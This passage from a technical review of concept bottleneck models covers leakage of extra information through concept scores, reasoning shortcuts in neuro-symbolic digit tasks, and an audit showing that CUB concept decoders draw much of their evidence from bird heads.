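Rounding the scores and training f on true labels both limit leakage, but they usually reduce accuracy somewhat. *There Was Never a Bottleneck* instead proposes Minimal Concept Bottleneck Models, whose training objective penalizes any information a concept's score carries about the input beyond the concept itself, I(Ĉ;X|C).

For a true-or-false concept, the penalty grows with the squared distance between the decoder's raw output, or logit, and a fixed target, which is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. Scores of 0.1 and 0.3 correspond to logits of −2.20 and −0.85, which have squared distances from −3 of about 0.6 and 4.6. Training therefore lowers species B's logit more strongly, until the two species have nearly the same value. Training also adds random noise to the values, which hides small remaining differences.

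By design, the concept list in these experiments omitted some properties of the images. In MPI3D, which shows objects on a robot arm, the task was to name the object's shape, and the omitted properties included the arm's horizontal position. "Retained" in the table is the share of uncertainty about the omitted, task-related properties that a classifier could remove if given the model's internal concept values in addition to the true concepts.

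| Model | MPI3D: retained / class accuracy | Shapes3d: retained / class accuracy | CUB: retained / class accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No concepts | 35.0% / 100.0% | 45.5% / 100.0% | 3.8% / 77.4% |
| Standard bottleneck | 28.1% / 99.9% | 18.1% / 100.0% | 3.8% / 77.6% |
| Concept embedding model | 43.2% / 100.0% | 15.8% / 100.0% | 3.9% / 77.5% |
| Minimal, weak penalty | 10.7% / 92.7% | 2.5% / 100.0% | 3.4% / 78.3% |
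| Minimal, strong penalty | 0.0% / 24.9% | 0.0% / 30.1% | 2.4% / 73.5% |

The drop in accuracy with a strong penalty shows that the listed concepts contain little information about shape. Models that passed only rounded concepts to f performed about as poorly, with accuracies of 24.2% on MPI3D and 29.7% on Shapes3d. The standard bottleneck's near-perfect accuracy on these datasets therefore came mostly from leakage. On CUB, the differences in retained information are small compared with the margins of error, and the strong penalty lowered accuracy by about four points.

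With the weak penalty on Shapes3d, the model retained almost nothing about the omitted properties by this measure, but it still classified every shape correctly, although the concepts seem to allow only about 30% accuracy. Its concept scores must have contained information about the shape itself, which the measure doesn't count.

Weak and medium penalties gave the best results under intervention, particularly when only some concepts were corrected. Standard bottlenecks sometimes made more errors as more concepts were corrected. The methods hardly differed on AwA2, a set of animal photographs where all the models retained little extra information.

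Galliamov and colleagues penalise all the information the concept layer retains about the photograph, I(X;Ĉ). This penalty is less targeted, because some of that information is about the concepts themselves, and so it partly works against the concept loss. They tested two versions of the penalty on seven kinds of bottleneck model. On CUB, both versions raised species accuracy for all seven, for example from 70.8% to about 72.7% for joint training with soft scores. On aPY, a set of photographs of animals and objects, one version raised a similar model from 79.7% to 86.0%, close to the 86.6% of a network without concepts. Results on AwA2 were mixed, and two of the seven models became less accurate with either version.

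Galliamov and colleagues also report less leakage and more reliable interventions, but the gains in accuracy aren't evidence of either. If a model had been using leaked information about the class, removing it should make the model less accurate, as it did on MPI3D. The penalty may improve accuracy by reducing overfitting, in which a network memorises details of its training images that don't apply to new ones.

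### The case for keeping some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage exists but disputes that researchers should always try to eliminate it, because most real concept lists are incomplete. If a list of animal concepts omits "scales", a model restricted to that list can't reliably recognise reptiles. Such gaps are common because labels are expensive and nobody knows in advance which concepts a future task will need. Machine-written lists have gaps too, since models that use them still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks. User studies suggest that people are unwilling to give up much accuracy for interpretability. A useful model therefore needs information about the input that even perfect concept values would lack, and f gets it through leakage, which in this account includes side channels.

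On this view, leakage is benign if the bottleneck supplies the class information that the concept list misses, and keeps the information about each concept in a separate part that a person can overwrite without destroying the rest. To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a second class loss to training, computed with every concept set to its true value. In the two-species example, f would then have to tell the birds apart with "striped breast" set to 0 for both. It couldn't use the gap between 0.1 and 0.3, so the extra information would have to move to a part of the bottleneck that corrections don't change.

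The main test used only 22 of CUB's 112 concepts. A hybrid model with 500 unnamed features, trained with the added loss, identified 73.3% of the birds, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained bottleneck without those features. The two models detected the 22 concepts about equally well (AUC 0.937 for the hybrid and 0.939 for the bottleneck). The hybrid also did better across a series of interventions.

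Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five concepts with the largest weights in each model's f for each species. The hybrid trained with the added loss shared an average of 4.31 of the five with the independent model. Two independent bottlenecks from separate training runs shared 4.45, and a hybrid trained without the added loss shared 2.01 with the independent model. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that the well-trained hybrid uses concepts much as a model without leakage does, and that it is unclear in what sense the hybrid is less interpretable.

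The weights are weaker evidence than they seem because comparing the top five ignores hundreds of small weights on unnamed features, which can together outweigh five large ones. After several corrections, the hybrid was more accurate than the independent model with all 22 concepts corrected, so the unnamed features must have affected the results, and for some birds the named concepts can't explain the answer.

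Espinosa Zarlenga responds that a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either if its concept list is incomplete. This seems to confuse the model's prediction with the correct class. A model without leakage may misidentify many birds, but its scores and weights fully explain every prediction, including the wrong ones. Allowing leakage makes the model more accurate but leaves only a partial account of how its scores lead to classes.

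Leakage can also make interventions useless. With the 22-concept list, correcting concepts didn't improve large hybrids, jointly trained models that used logits, or concept embedding models trained without random interventions. The added loss fixed this in all three and lengthened the training of a concept embedding model by only about 10%.

Leakage is a harder problem when new data differ from the training data. Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges that it may then severely affect interventions, citing an earlier paper with colleagues, *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (2025). This may be because correcting a concept in a concept embedding model selects the vector for "present" or "absent", but the photograph still determines what that vector contains. A blurred or unusual photograph could produce a vector unlike any that f received in training, and entering the right concept wouldn't replace it.

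Skirzyński and colleagues' robots allow a related test, because the foot shapes left off the concept list were also missing from the training data. Leakage carried the missing information into the concept embedding model's vectors, but in a form that f hadn't learned to use. A simple classifier trained on the vectors of robots with new feet could tell pointed feet from flat ones at least 99% of the time. But when the researchers trained this classifier only on robots with familiar feet, its accuracy on the new ones ranged from 30% to 90% across four training runs. The embedding model itself was right about 91% of the time on robots with familiar feet and 76% on those with new feet. Even with perfect corrections, neither this model nor the probabilistic and energy-based ones outperformed the network without concepts.

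## Whether the decoder has learned the concept it names

Suppose a decoder for handwritten digits labels every 3 as a 7 and every 7 as a 3, with full confidence, and reads the other eight digits correctly. A class predictor for even and odd still gets every answer right, because both digits are odd, but its explanations for 3s and 7s are false. The scores don't leak, because the wrong label carries exactly as much information about parity as the right one.

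A decoder can fail to learn the concept it names when nobody has labelled the concepts and the class labels don't determine them. It can also fail when the concepts are labelled, if it can match the labels without using the feature they name.

### Counting the assignments that fit

A reasoning shortcut is a solution that gets the classes right but gives the concepts the wrong meanings. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) surveys the research on these shortcuts. Most of this research concerns neuro-symbolic systems, which combine a neural network with logical rules. In these systems, the designer writes the rule f by hand and trains g on class labels alone, expecting the rule to make the concepts take on their intended meanings.

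On MNIST even/odd, the parity rule can't establish that the decoder has learned the right digit concepts. A decoder that treats all images of a digit alike can send each of the five even digits to any of the five even concepts, and each odd digit to any of the five odd ones. That makes 5⁵ × 5⁵ = 9,765,625 assignments. All of them predict parity perfectly, but only one names every digit correctly. More images don't help, since the wrong assignments also give the right parity for every new image.

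Extra requirements shrink the number:

| What training requires besides correct parity | Assignments left |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 9,765,625 |
| Different digits get different concepts | 5! × 5! = 14,400 |
| 0 and 1 get their correct concepts | 5⁸ = 390,625 |
| 0 to 7 get their correct concepts | 5² = 25 |
| 0 to 7 get their correct concepts, and different digits get different ones | 1 |

Labelling eight of the ten digits is therefore enough if the decoder must also distinguish all ten. Without any labels, this requirement still leaves 14,399 wrong assignments, including the one that swaps 3 and 7.

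A more informative class can replace concept labels. Suppose each input is a pair of digit images, the class is the sum of the digits, and the same decoder reads both images. Pairs of identical digits then determine which concept the decoder must assign to each digit, because the ten sums from 0 + 0 to 9 + 9 are all different. If the class is only whether the sum is even, identical digits always give "even", so these pairs can't distinguish one digit from another.

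The training data must also contain pairs that rule out wrong readings. In an example from the survey, the only training pairs are 4 and 5, with the sum 9, and 3 and 2, with the sum 5. A decoder that reads 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4 gets both sums right. Adding a pair of 5s with the sum 10 forces it to read 5 correctly, and therefore 4 as well. Adding a 5 and a 3 with the sum 8 then forces it to read 3 correctly, and therefore 2.

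### Shortcuts when the rule is known

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, gave a general formula for this kind of count. Let α be a function that turns the true concepts c of an input into the concepts the decoder reports. The number of perfect solutions is the number of functions α for which

f(α(c)) = f(c) for every combination c in the training data.

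One of these is the correct solution, α(c) = c, and the rest are shortcuts. The formula assumes that the image determines its true concepts and that the concepts determine the class. It covers only decoders that give a definite answer. Under the same assumptions, any mixture of perfect solutions also predicts the classes perfectly in systems based on probabilistic logic, so if there are two perfect solutions, there are infinitely many.

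The formula also shows where a designer can intervene. A stricter rule or a wider range of training examples rules out more functions. An additional training loss can penalise some functions, and a restricted architecture can make others impossible to represent.

Architecture made the largest difference in the first experiment. Marconato and colleagues trained three kinds of neuro-symbolic system to add two handwritten digits, with every combination of digits in the training data. Among the runs that learned the sums almost perfectly, between 82.9% and 100% had learned a shortcut. A network that processes both images together can output any two digits with the right sum. When the researchers made the decoder process each digit separately, the share fell to zero.

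They got the same result for the parity of three binary concepts, where the share fell from 100% to zero. But this remedy is more fragile than the result suggests, because it depends on the number of bits. If one decoder reads every bit and confuses 0 with 1, the parity of three bits changes, so training corrects the mistake. With two bits, both flip and the parity stays the same, so the shortcut remains.

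Separate processing also failed when the training data covered few combinations. In MNIST-EvenOdd, which differs from the single-digit task above, the goal is to predict the sum of two digits, but the training data includes only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. Since 4 + 8 and 5 + 7 both make 12, a decoder can read even digits as odd ones and still get the sums right.

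The table shows the F1 score for the digits under several remedies. DeepProbLog calculates the probability of each sum from the digit probabilities. During training, the semantic loss penalises predictions that break the rule. Logic tensor networks express the rule in fuzzy logic.

| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic tensor networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Reconstructing the image from the concepts | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
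| Spreading predictions over all concepts | 0.1% | 0.1% | 53.9% |
| Concept labels | 0.1% | 21.5% | 0.2% |
| Concept labels and spreading | 88.0% | 41.5% | 98.6% |
| All three | 96.2% | 47.2% | 98.5% |

Without a remedy, the F1 scores for the sums were between 85% and 99%. The digit scores near zero are far below the roughly 10% expected from random guessing, which shows that the decoders had learned to misread the digits consistently. Concept labels alone often failed, presumably because they covered too few of the digits. No single remedy worked for all three systems, and even with all the remedies combined, the semantic loss system scored below 50%.

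Training on a second task worked better. With three digit pairs and only their sums, the digit scores were close to zero, but adding the products raised them to between 98.3% and 99.8%. The sum and product of two numbers determine the numbers but not their order, so few wrong readings could satisfy both tasks. Most applications don't have a second task that complements the first so well.

Marconato and colleagues also tested DeepProbLog on BDD-OIA, a collection of driving scenes with 21 concepts, such as whether an obstacle is present. When trained only on the correct driving actions, it had F1 scores of 71.4% for actions and 39.4% for concepts. Adding concept labels raised the concept score to 60.5% but lowered the action score to 68.2%, so choosing between the two models by action score alone would have favored the one with the worse concepts.

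### Shortcuts when the rule is learned too

An ordinary bottleneck learns f as well, which leaves more room for error. On MNIST even/odd, this means learning which of the ten concept values count as even. Across all possible choices, about 6.9 billion pairs of g and f predict parity perfectly.

Some of these pairs are harmless. If g uses the output named "three" for every 7 and the output named "seven" for every 3, and nobody has relied on the names yet, a person can swap the two names. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines a model as having the intended semantics if its concepts match the true ones after reordering and one-to-one renaming, and if f undoes these changes before applying the correct rule. Any other model that fits the training data perfectly has a joint reasoning shortcut.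 In the digit example, 10! = 3,628,800 of the 6.9 billion pairs have the intended semantics, about one in 1,900.

They prove a condition under which training must find the right concepts. If a task has no joint shortcuts among models that give definite answers, then every model that fits the data perfectly has the intended semantics. The theorem needs three assumptions:

- The image determines its true concepts.
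- The true concepts determine the class.
- The class predictor never becomes more confident when g hedges between two sets of concepts that lead to different classes.

The last assumption holds for most of the tested architectures. The first fails for many photographs, because a photograph of a bird from behind doesn't show the colour of its throat. The theorem also applies only to perfect models with unlimited data, so we can use it to identify a safe task but not to predict how good the concepts will be after ordinary training.

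The experiments closely matched the theory. A bottleneck trained without concept labels or the rule of addition learned to add two digits, with an F1 score of 0.98 for the sums and 0.99 for the digits. When the class was only the parity of the sum, the F1 score was 0.90 for the class and 0.09 for the digits. Bortolotti and colleagues found the best match between the learned and true concepts before scoring them, so learning the right digits under different names doesn't explain the low digit score.

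Many of the models seem to have learned parity instead of digits. Concept collapse measures the share of concept values that a decoder never uses. Two of the models had a collapse score of 0.80, meaning they used two of the ten digit values. The task requires only two, one for even and one for odd.

Changing the data exposes such solutions. In another experiment, the training data never paired an even first digit with an odd second digit, so it contained only three of the four parity patterns. A model can fit these three by assigning 1 to odd digits and 0 to even ones, then subtracting the second value from the first. The result is 1 for an odd digit followed by an even one, 0 for two digits of the same parity, and −1 for an even digit followed by an odd one, a value that never occurred in training. The table shows the F1 score for the class.

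| Labels given in training | Familiar patterns | New pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Classes only | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Classes, and examples of the rule | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Classes and all concepts | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Classes, all concepts and examples of the rule | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The examples of the rule pair true digits with the right class. These examples don't help on their own, because g still outputs the wrong digits to f. Concept labels alone aren't enough either, because f can learn a simpler rule that happens to fit the three familiar patterns. Even with both, f had an F1 score of only 0.69 when given the true digits of the new pattern, with large differences between runs.

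Bortolotti and colleagues also tried remedies that need no additional labels, including image reconstruction and spreading predictions over all concepts. Adding these to concept labels didn't improve the concepts or the rule. Contrastive learning, which trains a decoder to give altered copies of one image the same concepts and different images different ones, prevented collapse. But a decoder that distinguishes ten digits can still mislabel them, and contrastive learning didn't improve the scores for concept quality.

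### Labels that describe the species

Concept labels for every training image often don't rule out these mistakes on CUB, because most researchers give all photographs of a species the same labels. A decoder can then identify the species and output its attributes without detecting them in the image. For example, a song sparrow photographed from behind gets a high score for "striped breast", and the score counts as correct under the shared labels.

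This answer makes the explanation circular. The explanation gives the striped breast as the reason for classifying the bird as a song sparrow, but the model inferred the stripes from other signs that the bird is a song sparrow. The answer can still be defended, since the bird does have a striped breast and a birdwatcher who recognised the species from its back would say the same.

*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) finds that the species-level labels match what annotators saw in the photograph for about 82% of image-concept pairs, or about 84% when counting only the answers annotators were most certain of. In almost two thirds of the disagreements, the annotator saw a feature that the species-level label marks as absent, so hidden body parts explain only some of them.

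Saralajew and colleagues argue that a decoder that followed the evidence in each photograph would agree with the species-level labels only about 82% of the time, while common bottleneck models reach about 95%. Accuracy far above 82% would then be a sign that the decoder recognises species. The warning is reasonable, but 82% isn't a strict limit, because some disagreements are mistakes by the single annotator who looked at each photograph, and a careful decoder wouldn't have to repeat them.

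They also trained classifiers to identify the species from the image-level annotations alone. The best was right 37.5% of the time, compared with 73% to 77% for two standard concept models trained on photographs with species-level labels. Noise in the annotations may explain part of the gap, as may details that yes-or-no answers leave out, such as how broad a stripe is. Still, the gap is large enough to raise the question of what else the models use.

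### Looking for the evidence in the picture

Researchers have checked for several years whether concept scores depend on the right part of the image. Saralajew and colleagues summarise four earlier studies:

- In 2021, Margeloiu and colleagues made saliency maps for individual concepts and found cases where the maps for wing pattern or leg colour covered the whole bird.
- In 2024, Huang and colleagues tested whether the strongest evidence for a concept lay near the matching body part, using the part locations that come with CUB. Most concepts in standard bottlenecks failed, with eight different image networks.
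- In 2025, Raman and colleagues covered parts of the image. This changed the concept accuracy of two models by at most 3.5 points, whether they covered the relevant part or an irrelevant one.
- Also in 2025, Jeon and colleagues deleted the region that a concept refers to. Scores from label-free bottlenecks kept 87% to 90% of their value.

These results suggest that many scores don't depend on the named part, but they don't show which design choice is responsible. Saralajew and colleagues varied the choices separately and found that the receptive field mattered most. The receptive field is the area of the image that can influence one feature. It can be the whole photograph in a standard network, but in a BagNet it is a small square patch. The number in a BagNet's name is the width of that patch in pixels.

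They trained decoders with each network on the species-level labels and then fitted a linear classifier to the finished concept scores.

| Image network | Training | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Concept labels | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| BagNet-33 | Concept labels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| BagNet-17 | Concept labels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| BagNet-9 | Concept labels | 76.2% | 15.9% |
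| BagNet-33 | Concept and species labels | 70.6% | 55.0% |

Species accuracy fell much faster than concept accuracy as the patches shrank from the whole image to 33 pixels, which suggests that much of the information about species came from a wider view. Very small patches also miss shapes and patterns a person would need to see, so the smallest receptive field isn't the most faithful one. Training BagNet-33 on species labels as well made its concept scores more informative about species but less accurate as measures of the concepts.

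Saralajew and colleagues note that changing the network may change more than its receptive field. They also note that 42.8% is close to the 37.5% from annotations alone, and conclude that BagNet-33's scores carry roughly as much information about species as the annotations do. That comparison is loose, because they also count the 25.2% reached by the same design trained on image-level labels as close to 37.5%.

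### Heads in place of breasts

With a BagNet, one can trace a concept score back to the patch that produced it. Saralajew and colleagues used this to compare two BagNet-33 decoders, one trained on species-level labels and the other on image-level labels. For each concept that was present and that the decoder had detected, they measured how far the highest-scoring patch was from the matching body part. The table gives the share of cases within about 34 pixels, on images 224 pixels wide. (That limit follows from the formula in the paper's appendix. The main text describes it as a share of the size of the box around the bird.)

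| Body part | Species-level labels | Image-level labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head and bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

With species-level labels, the decoder took most of its evidence from the head, even for concepts about the body, wings and tail. Heads are good for telling bird species apart, and every image of a species has the same concept labels, so a distinctive head can serve as evidence for all of that species' concepts. Neither the architecture nor high concept accuracy prevented this. The small patches limited how much of the bird the decoder could use at once, but training still determined which patch it used.

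Image-level labels only partly solved the problem. Evidence for body concepts moved towards the body, but the decoder still made almost no use of tails and legs. A stricter test compared concepts that describe two parts in the same way, such as the same colour on the wing and the breast, and measured how often the patch was closer to the correct part. The decoder with image-level labels passed 56.9% of the time and the one with species-level labels 51.9%, where chance is 50%.

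The researchers then blurred body parts and measured the change in the matching concept scores. The BagNet-33 decoder with species-level labels gives scores from −1 to 1. Blurring the head lowered its scores for head concepts by 0.755 on average, while blurring other parts lowered the scores for their concepts by only 0.135.

They ran the same test on a concept embedding model, which gives f a vector for each concept as well as a score. The scores, which run from 0 to 1, fell by only 0.034 when the matching part was blurred, and by half as much when the blur was in a random place. Yet the blur changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases, and a user watching the scores would have seen almost no reason for the change. The drop may be small partly because the logistic function used to calculate the score is nearly flat close to 1, so a logit that falls from 6 to 4 lowers the score by less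 than 0.02. The explanation is still poor, because the user sees the score and not the logit.

### When a correlated cue is good enough

A designer might argue that if the head always goes with the right breast, it doesn't matter which one the decoder looks at. Marconato and colleagues partly agree in their 2026 survey. A reasoning shortcut does no harm when the only goal is to predict classes correctly on data like the training data, and a system that applies a logical rule will still follow that rule whatever its concepts mean.

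The argument fails when the cue no longer reliably predicts the concept. Suppose a decoder detects striped breasts by looking for striped crowns, and the two match in 95% of the training photographs, so its accuracy there is 95%. In a region where half of the birds with striped crowns have plain breasts, half of its reports of a striped breast will be wrong, even though the decoder has not changed. Measuring its accuracy on the original data would not have revealed this problem.

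The same can happen when only the rule changes. Marconato and colleagues describe a car that learned to treat pedestrians as red lights. This causes no errors while the rule is to stop for both. If engineers reuse the decoder in an ambulance, which may pass red lights in an emergency, the ambulance can drive on when a pedestrian is in the road. A formal proof that the car always stops for the concept "pedestrian" wouldn't show that it stops for actual pedestrians, because the concept doesn't detect them.

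Explanations and corrections fail even without any change. Someone who looks at a bird's breast and corrects its score is changing a number that f learned to use as evidence from the head. Saralajew and colleagues didn't test corrections directly, so it's still unclear how much this reduces the benefit of corrections on CUB.

Testing the decoder on new classes, as Bogani and colleagues did with their sparrows, can show whether a cue is good enough. Another test, which needs no concept labels, is to train several models and compare their concepts. If the models predict the same classes but disagree about the concepts, at least some have learned shortcuts. Agreement is weaker evidence, since they may all have learned the same shortcut.

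### Image-level labels, anchors and prototypes

Labelling each photograph separately is the most direct remedy for the problem on CUB, but the existing image-level labels are hard to learn from. In the audit, decoders trained and tested on them had AUCs of 0.64 to 0.70, where guessing gives 0.5, compared with 0.83 to 0.90 for species-level labels. Some of this gap comes from errors in the test labels, and some from decoders scoring well on species-level labels by recognising the species. Better annotations, with several people labelling each photograph and a separate answer for "not visible", would probably help more than a new architecture, but they would cost more.

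Marconato and colleagues point out in their survey that, even with image-level labels, a flexible decoder can match the labels on every combination of concepts it has seen and be wrong on the others. In the worst case, people would have to label every possible combination to prevent this. Processing each object separately avoids some of this work, because a decoder that has learned to recognize a 3 next to a 5 can also recognize it next to an 8. A bird's breast and head are harder to separate.

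For tasks without concept labels, a few examples can go a long way. Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, use a single labelled image of each concept, called an anchor, together with altered copies of it. Their method, Soft-PNet, works in four steps:

1. Average the features of each anchor and its copies to get a prototype for the concept.
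2. List concept combinations that fit the known class. For two digits with a sum of 10, there are nine, from (1, 9) to (9, 1).
3. Give more weight to the combinations whose prototypes are closest to the features of the actual images.
4. Train the decoder towards the weighted combinations, and repeat as its features improve.

On MNIST-EvenOdd, the two-digit task where no single remedy had worked for every system, Soft-PNet identified 96% of the digits, compared with 27% for an earlier method that searched the same combinations without anchors. On small Sudoku boards filled with handwritten digits, the figures were 99% and 32%. An older method that also used one anchor per concept did about as well, so the anchors probably account for most of the gain. Soft-PNet's main advantage over that method is that designers don't have to write a new loss function for every task.

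This improvement required only ten labelled digits. But the method relies on images of one concept lying close together in the network's features, and all three tasks used handwritten digits or simple drawn shapes. A photograph used as an anchor for "striped breast" also shows a head, a back and a branch. The decoder could associate the anchor with any of these instead, and the other photographs closest to it may be of the same species. According to the survey, anchoring by prototypes succeeded on several artificial tasks but did not remove all shortcuts on the driving scenes.

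Prototypes can also let a person check what a concept means. Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues presented prototype-grounded concept models at ICML 2026, in a paper on making concept alignment verifiable. According to Saralajew and colleagues, these models compute their concept prototypes on separate image parts supplied by a segmentation system. If the prototype for "striped breast" showed a head, a user could see the mistake without any statistics.

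On CUB, however, these models treat the whole photograph as one part and don't use a segmentation system. The prototype for "striped breast" therefore shows a whole bird, and a user who sees a song sparrow can't tell whether the model matched its breast, its head or its species. To find out, someone would still have to cover the breast and see whether the score falls.
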